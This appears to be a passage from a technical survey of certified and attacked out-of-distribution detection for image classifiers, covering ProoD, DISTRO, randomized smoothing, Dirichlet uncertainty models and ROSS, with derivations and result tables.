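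GOOD also gives no useful guarantee on FPR at 95% TPR for CIFAR-10. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with a different set of outliers, their attack got 24.7% of LSUN classroom photographs past the threshold, but the certificates could not rule out that all of them would pass.

### Verifying networks not trained for it

The same intervals give almost no information about networks trained in other ways. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed them for ordinary classifiers, outlier exposure and ACET, and the average upper bound on confidence was 100.0% for each. In *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues tried to get useful certificates for such networks with a more precise proof method.

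Their method uses Lagrange multipliers, which restore some of the connections between layers that a box discards. In the earlier two-input example, both hidden units stay in their linear range, so $h_1=x_1-x_2$ and $h_2=x_1+x_2-0.5$. For any numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the logit difference is at most

$$\max_{h}\big[(2-\lambda_1)h_1-(1+\lambda_2)h_2\big]+\max_{x}\big[\lambda_1(x_1-x_2)+\lambda_2(x_1+x_2-0.5)\big],$$

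where $h$ and $x$ range over their boxes independently. This is a valid bound because the terms with $\lambda$ cancel whenever $h$ really comes from $x$. Setting both multipliers to 0 gives 1.0, the IBP result. Setting $\lambda_1=2$ and $\lambda_2=-1$ makes the first part zero and the second part 0.8, which is the exact answer. For a real network, the method searches for good multipliers by gradient descent. Stopping early leaves a looser bound but never a wrong one, as long as the final evaluation is itself exact or an upper bound.

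Berrada and colleagues extended this idea to networks with random components, whose confidence is an average over many possible predictions. They tested Monte Carlo dropout networks and a small Bayesian network. The table compares their guarantees with those from a form of bound propagation, again as AUROC in percent.

| Network | Normal data and outliers | Radius | Bound propagation | Multipliers | Attacked |
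|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 256 units | digits, letters | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Bayesian, 256 units | digits, letters | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| Dropout, LeNet | digits, letters | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| Dropout, LeNet | digits, letters | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| Dropout, VGG-64 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

The multipliers made several empty guarantees meaningful, but the radii are small. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one pixel level, and GOOD80 has a higher guarantee at ten times that radius. The gaps between the guaranteed and attacked figures are also wide. For the Bayesian network, the attacked figure is higher at the larger radius. A true worst case cannot improve as the radius grows, so the attack at 0.05 must have missed more damaging images within that radius.

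In a further experiment, Berrada and colleagues considered random noise instead of an attacker. They used a small MNIST network and allowed any noise distribution in which no pixel changes by more than 0.04 and large changes are rare in a precisely defined sense. Treating the noise as a worst-case attack gave a guaranteed AUROC of 5.4%, and using both conditions in the proof raised it to 23.2%.

The computation for the VGG-64 network took about seven minutes per image. The exact treatment of the softmax also takes time proportional to $3^K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is 59,049 for ten classes but about $5\times10^{47}$ for a hundred, so using CIFAR-100 as the normal data would require a different final step. Berrada and colleagues also note that the result still depends heavily on the initial bounds for each layer, and that every random quantity must have a bounded range, which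 is why they cut off the Bayesian network's weight distributions at three standard deviations.

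## A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD's limits on depth and accuracy come from using one network both to classify normal images and to certify low confidence around outliers. ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, separates these tasks. An ordinary deep network classifies the images, and a small certified network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution.

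As in CCU, the final probability of class $y$ is a blend, $p_y=w\,q_y+(1-w)/K$, where $q_y$ is the classifier's own probability. The weight now comes from the discriminator's single output $g(x)$:

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}.$$

A trained network separates photographs somewhat better than CCU's Gaussian mixtures, and interval bounds can limit its output in a ball of pixel changes.

### The bound on confidence

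Suppose the interval bounds prove that $w$ stays at or below $\bar w$ throughout the ball around an outlier. The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so for every input $x'$ in the ball

$$p_y(x')\le w(x')+\frac{1-w(x')}{K}\le\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar w.$$

With ten classes and $\bar w=0.3$, the limit is $0.1+0.9\times0.3=0.37$. No class can exceed 37%, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain.

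The proof doesn't depend on the classifier, which can have any architecture. As with CCU, blending doesn't affect accuracy. The classifier usually has low confidence on clean outliers because its training includes outlier exposure, so a mediocre discriminator does little harm. Under attack, the classifier may become highly confident, and the discriminator alone must then keep the combined confidence low.

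### Training the two networks

The discriminator trains first. With normal images $x_i$ and outliers $z_j$, it minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\log\big(1+e^{\bar g(z_j)}\big),$$

where $\bar g(z_j)$ is the interval upper bound on $g$ in the ball of radius 0.01 around the outlier. Normal images enter without any perturbation. The network has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's. Meinke and colleagues found its training very stable, unlike GOOD's.

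The classifier then trains with the outlier exposure loss, applied to the blended probabilities $p_y$ instead of its own probabilities $q_y$. The discriminator stays fixed, because further training without the interval bounds would destroy its guarantee. The researchers call this semi-joint training. Blending the discriminator with an already trained outlier exposure classifier also works, but gives weaker guarantees. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine types of animals, semi-joint training raised the guaranteed AUROC for photographs of aircraft from 59.7% to 67.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was under two points for most outliers. The classifier probably doesn't need to lower its confidence as much on images resembling outliers that the discriminator already rejects. Separate training may still suit a deployed system whose owner can't retrain the classifier.

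Between the two stages, the researchers add a constant $\Delta\ge0$ to the discriminator's output. This bias shift multiplies the predicted odds that an input is in-distribution by $e^\Delta$. The discriminator's loss gives normal images and worst-case outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were attacks, so $w$ tends to be low even for normal images. A shift of 3 corresponds to assuming about 20 normal inputs for every outlier.

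The shift improves detection of clean outliers but weakens the guarantee. Without a shift, a normal image with $w=0.5$ provably scores higher than the outlier with $\bar w=0.3$ if the classifier gives the normal image's top class more than 64%. With $\Delta=3$, the outlier's weight rises to 0.90 and the normal image's to 0.95, and the limit on the outlier's confidence rises from 37% to 91%. The classifier must then give the normal image's top class at least 94.7% for the same guarantee.

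Meinke and colleagues tried shifts from 0 to 6, using held-out images from the source of the training outliers. Among the shifts whose clean AUROC was higher than outlier exposure's, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. If there were none, they chose the shift with the highest clean AUROC. This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. They did not learn the shift during training, because training would make it large to raise the classifier's confidence on normal images, and the guarantee would be lost.

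### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also corrects the tendency of ReLU networks to become more confident as inputs get farther from the training data. This correction requires every weight in the discriminator's output layer to be negative. The researchers enforce this by writing each weight as $-e^{h}$ and training $h$.

The last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so its outputs are never negative. The output layer multiplies them by negative weights and adds a constant, so $g$ never exceeds that constant. This alone keeps the confidence below 100% everywhere.

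The theorem also gives the limit of the class probabilities along a ray $\beta x$ as $\beta$ grows. The discriminator eventually stays in one linear region, where the last hidden layer outputs $\beta Ux+d$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $d$. These outputs can't become negative, so no entry of $Ux$ can be negative. If $Ux\neq0$, at least one hidden unit grows without limit, and its negative weight drives $g$ towards minus infinity. Then $w$ goes to 0 and every class probability goes to $1/K$.

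For example, suppose $g=3-0.5h_1-0.2h_2$, where $h_1=0.4\beta$ and $h_2=1$ along some ray. Then $w$ is 93% at $\beta=1$ and 23% at $\beta=20$. With ten classes, the confidence can't exceed 31% at $\beta=20$ or 10.5% at $\beta=40$.

The condition $Ux\neq0$ fails if no unit in the last hidden layer grows along the ray, in which case $w$ levels off instead of falling. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by starting from random points on a sphere of radius 100 and taking 20,000 gradient steps to increase $g$, returning to the sphere after each step. They then repeated this at radius 1,000. Across 100 directions found this way, even the highest value of $w$ fell to zero farther out. This is good evidence that violations are rare, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

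CCU's theorem gives a distance beyond which confidence is low in every direction, while ProoD's describes only confidence in the limit along each ray. For real photographs, ProoD relies on its interval bounds.

### Guarantees close to what attacks achieve

On CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 94.99% of test images correctly, compared with 94.91% for outlier exposure and 95.01% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.2 points below the ordinary classifier, and on Restricted ImageNet its 97.25% was the highest of the three. The training outliers came from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, or from the other ImageNet classes. These are AUROC figures in percent at a radius of 0.01, with attacks on outliers only:

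| Normal data | Outliers | Outlier exposure, no attack | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | smooth noise | 99.9 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
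| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | smooth noise | 99.5 | 98.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 26.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 76.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 89.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 86.9 |
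| Restricted ImageNet | smooth noise | 98.0 | 98.6 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 74.0 |

On clean outliers, ProoD is within 1.3 points of outlier exposure in every row. Under attack, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell to 2.7% or less, so even ProoD's guarantees below 50% are an improvement.

The attacked and guaranteed figures differ by at most 1.4 points. The proof assumes that the attacker can make the classifier fully confident, and on these outliers the attacks evidently come close to that. The interval bounds on the small discriminator must also be nearly exact. Neither a stronger attack nor a more precise proof could therefore change these results much, which is unusual among the defences covered so far.

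The agreement doesn't extend to every kind of outlier. For uniform noise with CIFAR-10 as normal data, the guaranteed AUROC is 35.0%, but the attacks reduced the measured AUROC only to 94.7%. The discriminator hardly separates this noise from real images, with a clean AUROC of 53.8%, so the classifier must be rejecting the noise, and the proof doesn't account for that. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would reduce the measured AUROC further.

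The last column of the table shows that the blend always has a weaker guarantee than its own discriminator. This follows from the bound, which also limits the confidence of normal images. A normal image $x$ can provably outrank an attacked outlier only if $w(x)$ is higher than the outlier's $\bar w$ and the classifier is confident enough about $x$. The second requirement is harder to meet on CIFAR-100, where the classifier is wrong about almost a quarter of normal images and the shift of 5 has pushed most weights towards 1.

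A better discriminator would raise all the guarantees, but making the network larger doesn't seem to improve it. The researchers trained ten discriminators with different widths and five to eight layers, and found no relation between size and performance. The one they used separates clean CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 62.9%.

### Comparison with GOOD and with larger changes

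When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 on the same training outliers, its guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 47.1% against CIFAR-100, 43.4% against SVHN, 70.6% against LSUN classrooms and 72.9% against smooth noise. All but the SVHN figure are higher than ProoD's AUROC under attack, so GOOD80 is provably the more robust of the two models on the other three kinds of outlier, though by very little on CIFAR-100. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 87.4% and a clean AUROC of 76.7% on CIFAR-100, 13 points below ProoD's. Operators would presumably prefer ProoD if they expect few attacks, but might not if they expect many.

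ProoD's guarantees also remain fairly strong at 8/255, about three times the training radius. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUROC was 39.2% on CIFAR-100, 46.9% on SVHN, 50.2% on LSUN classrooms and 30.4% on smooth noise. Attacks on the same outliers reduced the AUROC of the retrained ATOM and ACET models to at most 9.6%. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, ProoD's guarantees ranged from 8.1% to 18.1%. For Restricted ImageNet, they were 42.8% on flowers and about 56% on cars and aircraft.

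### What remains at a working threshold

A deployed detector has to use a single threshold. The table gives FPR at 95% TPR, in percent, at a radius of 0.01:

| Normal data | Outliers | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, proven limit | Discriminator alone, no attack | Discriminator alone, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
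| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 85.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | flowers | 18.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | aircraft | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 51.0 | 67.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | cars | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 51.7 | 63.7 |

ProoD gives no useful protection at this threshold. The attacks got practically every outlier accepted, so the proven limits of about 100% are not due to a loose proof. On Restricted ImageNet, ProoD rejected every clean photograph of a car but accepted every attacked one.

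A guaranteed AUROC of 58.3% on LSUN classrooms means that, on average, 58.3% of normal images provably score higher than an attacked classroom photograph, while the other 41.7% may score lower. A threshold strict enough to stop a typical attacked classroom photograph would therefore reject roughly four in ten normal images. For aircraft the figure would be about a third, and few applications could tolerate either rate.

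The threshold in the table is low because it has to admit normal images that are hard for the classifier. Suppose the threshold is 70% for CIFAR-10. The certificate then rules out an attacked outlier only if $\bar w$ is below 0.67 after the shift, which means below 0.09 before it. Few outliers seem to have such a low limit.

Meinke and colleagues describe non-trivial bounds on the false positive rate under attack as "beyond all current methods, including ProoD". Their own discriminator is a partial exception, since on Restricted ImageNet it alone provably rejects about a third of attacked flowers, aircraft and cars, though none of the smooth noise. They blend it with a classifier because it is much worse than ProoD on clean outliers. A system could instead apply two thresholds and reject an input if either the discriminator or the classifier gives it a low score. This would keep part of the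 discriminator's guarantee but cause some extra false alarms. Meinke and colleagues don't test this approach.

ProoD can also use an adversarially trained classifier, which resists attacks on outliers far better than its usual one. The researchers attacked a public CIFAR-10 classifier of this kind with and without the discriminator, and adding the discriminator raised AUROC under attack by at most half a point. The guaranteed AUROC was only 10.3% to 18.8%, because the proof does not account for the classifier's robustness.

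### Dependence on training outliers

ProoD needs a suitable collection of training outliers, which Karunanayake and colleagues describe as a drawback of outlier exposure methods in general. The choice of collection affects the results even when both options are large sets of photographs. With 80 Million Tiny Images instead of OpenImages, ProoD's clean AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 89.8% to 96.0%, but its guaranteed AUROC fell from 46.1% to 41.9%. On smooth noise, the guaranteed AUROC rose from 38.2% to 55.8%. The creators of Tiny Images have withdrawn it because of offensive labels, so the OpenImages results are a fairer guide to what a new system could achieve.

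*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that needs no training outliers. It trains a network whose output can never change by more than the $L_2$ size of the change to its input. The network learns to estimate how far an image lies inside or outside the region of normal data. In place of outliers, training uses random noise that the method moves towards the region's current boundary. The limit on the network's output provides a certificate without extra computation. An attack of size $\epsilon$ changes each score by at most $\epsilon$, so a normal image and an outlier stay correctly ranked if their scores differ by more than $2\epsilon$, even when the attacker alters both.

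With one MNIST digit at a time as normal data, the average AUROC was 95.5% on clean images, with a guarantee of 93.2% at an $L_2$ radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 57.4% and 53.1%. The guaranteed AUROC is close to the clean one on both datasets, but the detector barely works on photographs even without an attack. The radius is also small. The changes that ProoD's certificate covers can have an $L_2$ size of up to 0.55, about 18 times as large. Béthune and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how much two photographs differ.

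### Attempts to improve on ProoD

The closest successor is DISTRO, from Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It keeps ProoD's discriminator and adds one step of noise removal by a diffusion model before the classifier, so that the classifier sees less of the perturbation. Averaged over eight collections of outliers at a radius of 0.01, the results for published ProoD models were as follows, in percent:

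| Normal data | Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, attacked | 64.2 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, guaranteed | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, attacked | 86.5 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, proven limit | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC, attacked | 43.8 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC, guaranteed | 37.7 | 37.5 |

The proof already assumes that the attacker controls the classifier completely, so protecting the classifier better can't improve the guarantee. DISTRO's true worst case on CIFAR-10 could therefore be anywhere between 59.5% and 83.2%, a much wider range than ProoD's.

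Some of the apparent gain may come from weaker attacks. Franco and colleagues reused the attack settings from the ProoD paper. They note that the randomness of a diffusion model makes standard attacks much less effective, although they found very little randomness in a single denoising step. When they retrained every method with the same classifier design, DISTRO's lead under attack shrank to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100. At least one result in that comparison is impossible, because ATOM's guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% exceeds its AUROC of 62.8% under attack at the same radius.

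Other recent work has moved away from certificates against worst-case pixel changes. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang et al., 2025) presents a method that can check a wide range of detectors without access to their internals, but only for natural changes to the input. The method statistically estimates how fast the detection score can change and adds a safety factor, so its conclusions depend on that estimate being high enough. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a post-hoc detector meant to resist attacks on both normal images and outliers, but describes that resistance as empirical.

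## Smoothing the detector's score with random noise

Interval bounds give useful certificates only for fairly small, specially trained networks. Randomized smoothing works with any network, because its proof uses only the network's outputs. The certified diffusion classifier used it to vote on the class label over many noisy copies of an image. A detector can instead take the mean or median of its score over the copies.

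### How far a median score can move

Let $S$ be any detection score and $G$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. An attacker who changes an image $x$ by $\delta$ also shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, $x + G$, by $\delta$. If the length of $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the distribution of the scores $S(x + G)$ can't change much.

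To make this exact, pick a threshold $t$ and let $q(x)$ be the share of noisy copies that score above it. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, the attacker gains most if the inputs scoring above $t$ fill a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to $\delta$. Only the position along $\delta$ then matters, and in that one dimension the cloud is a normal distribution shifted by $\|\delta\|_2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative standard normal distribution, this gives

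$$q(x+\delta)\le\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(q(x)\big)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, turned this into a bound on the median. They wanted to certify systems that locate objects in pictures, but the result holds for any number that a network computes. If $m(x)$ is the median of the noisy scores and $Q_p(x)$ is the score below which a share $p$ of them lies, then for every change shorter than $\epsilon$

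$$Q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)\ \le\ m(x+\delta)\ \le\ Q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x).$$

For example, with a noise level of $\sigma=0.1$ and a radius of $\epsilon=0.05$, the ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(0.5)$ is 69.1%. The median score after an attack therefore lies between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the original input's noisy scores. If an outlier has a median score of 0.40 and a 69.1st percentile of 0.46, no attack within the radius can raise its smoothed score above 0.46.

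The same inequality, applied to the mean of a score between 0 and 1, gives a limit of 0.60 for an outlier with a mean of 0.40. The bound on the mean is looser here because it doesn't account for how tightly the scores cluster. It also requires a known range, so it doesn't apply to an unbounded score such as a Mahalanobis distance.

### Certificates and empirical gains

A Euclidean change of 0.05, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each pixel value by only about a quarter of one level in 255. ProoD's certificate covers changes of up to 0.01 in each pixel value, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 0.55. At $\sigma=0.1$, the bound for that length is a score that only about 15 in a billion noisy copies exceed. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 lowers the bound to the 87th percentile of the noisy copies' scores, but that much noise hides much of the photograph.

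The percentiles must also be estimated from a finite sample. Chiang and colleagues sort the sampled scores and use the binomial distribution to choose one that is very likely to exceed the true percentile. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% certainty, the example above requires about the 737th score instead of the 691st. The highest of $n$ scores still has probability $p^n$ of falling below the $p$-th quantile, which limits the radius that $n$ copies can certify. At $\sigma=0.1$ and 99.9% certainty, the largest possible radius is 0.07 with 25 copies, 0.32 with 10,000 and 0.38 with 100,000.

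Noise may also make known attacks less successful far beyond the certified radius, but no proof guarantees this. Within that radius, the certificate can fail only if the random noise samples are unrepresentative, which is unlikely. The certificate covers the smoothed score but not the original detector run once on the image.

### Dirichlet models under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, applied smoothing to Dirichlet-based uncertainty models. These networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. With three classes, parameters of 90, 5 and 5 and parameters of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 both give the first class an average probability of 90%, but the larger parameters indicate more certainty about that figure. A detector can measure the distribution's spread by its differential entropy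 and reject images with high entropy.

The researchers ran PGD on the differential entropy, altering either the normal images or the outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC. If CIFAR-10 images are the group to be found, which fits the figures, guessing gives about 28% and ranking every house number ahead of every CIFAR-10 image gives 15.4%. These are the results in percent, with attack radii that are presumably Euclidean:

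| Model | No attack | Normal images, 0.1 | Normal images, 0.5 | Outliers, 0.1 | Outliers, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |

At a radius of 0.5, most of the results are worse than guessing. On a set of sensor readings, PostNet's result against attacked outliers rose from 32.1% at a radius of 0.5 to 99.4% at a radius of 4. A larger radius can't improve the true worst case, so the attack at a radius of 4 must have failed to find it, although Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density model helps on such data.

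The certificates use a fixed threshold for each model and accept or reject an image by majority vote over its noisy copies, which is equivalent to comparing the median score with the threshold. The table shows the percentage of images whose decision is correct and provably holds within some radius, at $\sigma=0.1$.

| Model | Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training, SVHN | Training with noise, CIFAR-10 | Training with noise, SVHN |
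|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
| PriorNet | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| EvNet | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |

The average certified radius was at most 0.28. Training with noise helped three of the four models at this noise level, while training on attacked images mostly improved results on one group and worsened them on the other. A certificate can also apply to a mistake. The ordinarily trained PostNet wrongly rejected 74.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and those rejections were certified to withstand any change within an average radius of 0.17.

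In the published version of their paper, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) report that median smoothing made the models significantly more robust, whereas adversarial training had only a minor effect. Unlike a vote, a median doesn't need a fixed threshold, so it also allows bounds on measures such as AUROC. But smoothing is slower because it requires multiple runs of the network per image. Dirichlet models otherwise need only one, which Charpentier (2024) lists in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* as an advantage over ensembles and Bayesian networks.

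### Rejection as one more class

A single vote can decide both the label and whether to reject the input. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) count each noisy copy for a class if the classifier is confident, and for an extra "uncertain" class if it isn't. This gives two radii for changes to a normal image. Within the smaller one, the system keeps its confident label. Within the larger one, it may become uncertain but can't switch to a different confident label.

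Suppose that at $\sigma=0.25$, 80% of the copies are confident stop signs, 15% are uncertain and 5% are confident speed limits. The first radius is

$$\tfrac{0.25}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.80)-\Phi^{-1}(0.15)\big)=0.23.$$

For the second, the stop-sign and uncertain votes count together, which gives $\tfrac{0.25}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.95)-\Phi^{-1}(0.05)\big)=0.41$. An attacker therefore needs a larger change to make the car read a speed limit than to make it reject the sign.

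The two radii were often close. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, 58.9% of test images kept a correct, confident label within a radius of 0.4, and 60.9% could not receive a confident wrong label. Without the option to reject, the figure was 60.2%. The method used 1,000 noisy copies of each image to find the leading classes and usually another 100,000 to estimate their shares.

These certificates are for normal images. The same theorem would also apply to an outlier for which "uncertain" wins the vote, and would give a radius within which the outlier stays rejected.

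### DISTRO's two certificates

DISTRO combines ProoD's discriminator with a diffusion denoiser and a standard classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, which masks part of the attacker's pattern, and then denoises it. The denoised image tends to look like an ordinary photograph. Franco and colleagues use only one denoising step because with repeated steps the diffusion model would add content that wasn't in the original image.

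The denoiser clearly helps to protect labels. These are percentages for CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy on normal images | ProoD | Denoiser and outlier exposure classifier | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 2.7 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Certified by smoothing, $\sigma=0.12$ | 33.9 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| Certified by smoothing, $\sigma=0.25$ | 13.5 | 64.6 | 65.6 |

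The certified figures count any radius above zero, so they don't guarantee robustness at a particular size of change.

For outliers, DISTRO keeps the discriminator's certificate against pixel changes and adds a Euclidean one, which uses 10,000 noisy copies per image. Franco and colleagues prove that the smoothed confidence can rise by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of distance. If it starts at $p>1/2$, then within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ it stays below

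$$p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $p=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.12$, the radius is 0.03 and the limit is 0.80. The inequality behind median smoothing gives a tighter limit of 0.69 at the same radius. When $p$ is above about 0.66, the DISTRO formula exceeds 1 and gives no useful limit.

The larger problem is how Franco and colleagues convert these limits into a "guaranteed" Euclidean AUROC, which is 89.0% for DISTRO and 52.4% for ProoD on CIFAR-10. They replace the score of every image, normal or outlier, with its limit, and assign 0 to every image with $p\le1/2$. The limit always rises with $p$, so the remaining images keep their order. This AUROC therefore mostly measures how well the smoothed classifier separates clean normal images from clean outliers.

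For example, an outlier with $p=0.49$ counts as 0, although the general inequality allows a change of length 0.1 to raise $p$ to 0.79. ATOM gets 97.2% on this measure, higher than DISTRO, even though a pixel attack in the same study reduced ATOM's AUROC to 44.7%. A real guarantee would require fixing one radius and comparing the scores of normal images with the highest score each outlier could reach within that radius.

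Computing the Euclidean figure requires 10,000 runs of the diffusion model and the classifier for each image. In normal use, DISTRO runs each of them once, along with the small discriminator.

### ROSS and the stability of a score

ROSS also applies to an existing detector, but Stoica and colleagues compute no certificates for it. It makes 25 copies of an image, each with random noise of $\sigma=0.1$, and computes the median $M$ of their scores and the median absolute deviation $D$, the median distance of the scores from $M$. The idea is that scores vary more around outliers than around normal images, so a small $D$ should be evidence that the image is normal.

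Some outliers have scores that are low but very stable, and rewarding them would be a mistake. ROSS therefore adds a bonus only above a gate $S_{95}$, the median score that 95% of held-out normal images exceed:

$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},M)+\max(0,\,M-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{D}\Big),\qquad\lambda=0.05.$$

Suppose the gate is 0.60 and two images both have a median of 0.80, which exceeds the gate by 0.20. If $D$ is 0.01 for the first image, the factor is 6 and the score is 0.60 + 6 × 0.20 = 1.80. If $D$ is 0.05 for the second, the factor is 2 and the score is 1.00. An image with a median of 0.50 is below the gate, so its score stays at 0.50 however stable it is.

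An image passes a threshold of $S_{95}$ under ROSS exactly when its median does, so the bonus can't change any decision at that threshold. But with GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, ROSS lowered FPR at 95% TPR on clean CIFAR-10 to 45.8%, from 53.8% with the median alone. This is possible only if the gate from the held-out images was lower than the threshold that accepts 95% of the test images.

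On other data, the bonus made almost no difference. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 69.8% with it and 69.9% without it, and on ImageNet it was 84.2% either way. This is probably because outliers were not less stable there. As a score on its own, stability had an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. Stoica and colleagues didn't attack the median on its own, so the bonus may contribute little to robustness too.

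The noise level matters much more. These are AUROC figures in percent for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255:

| $\sigma$ | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

Performance on clean images is more than six points lower at $\sigma=0.1$ than at the lowest noise level, though Stoica and colleagues describe this loss as minimal.

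On CIFAR images, ROSS took 11.4 milliseconds per image and the MSP score took 9.6. The difference was small because the graphics card processed all 25 copies at once. If a large network or large photographs already keep the card busy, ROSS could take much closer to 25 times as long as the MSP score.

### Detectors that resist attacks in one direction

Stoica and colleagues compare ROSS with two detectors that shift an image before scoring it. ODIN shifts the image to raise its score, while PRO (2025) shifts it in several steps to lower the score, since confidence tends to drop more for outliers than for normal images.

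Each shift partly offsets one kind of attack. If an attacker has already raised the outliers' scores, ODIN can't raise them much further, but it still raises the scores of the untouched normal images, which restores some of the gap. If the attacker has lowered the normal images' scores, PRO lowers the outliers' scores too. Each shift can also make the opposite attack more damaging. The table shows AUROC in percent at 4/255. The fDBD score estimates how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.

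| Detector | CIFAR-10, normal images attacked | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-100, normal images attacked | CIFAR-100, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7 | 25.1 | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| ODIN | 50.4 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| fDBD | 58.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
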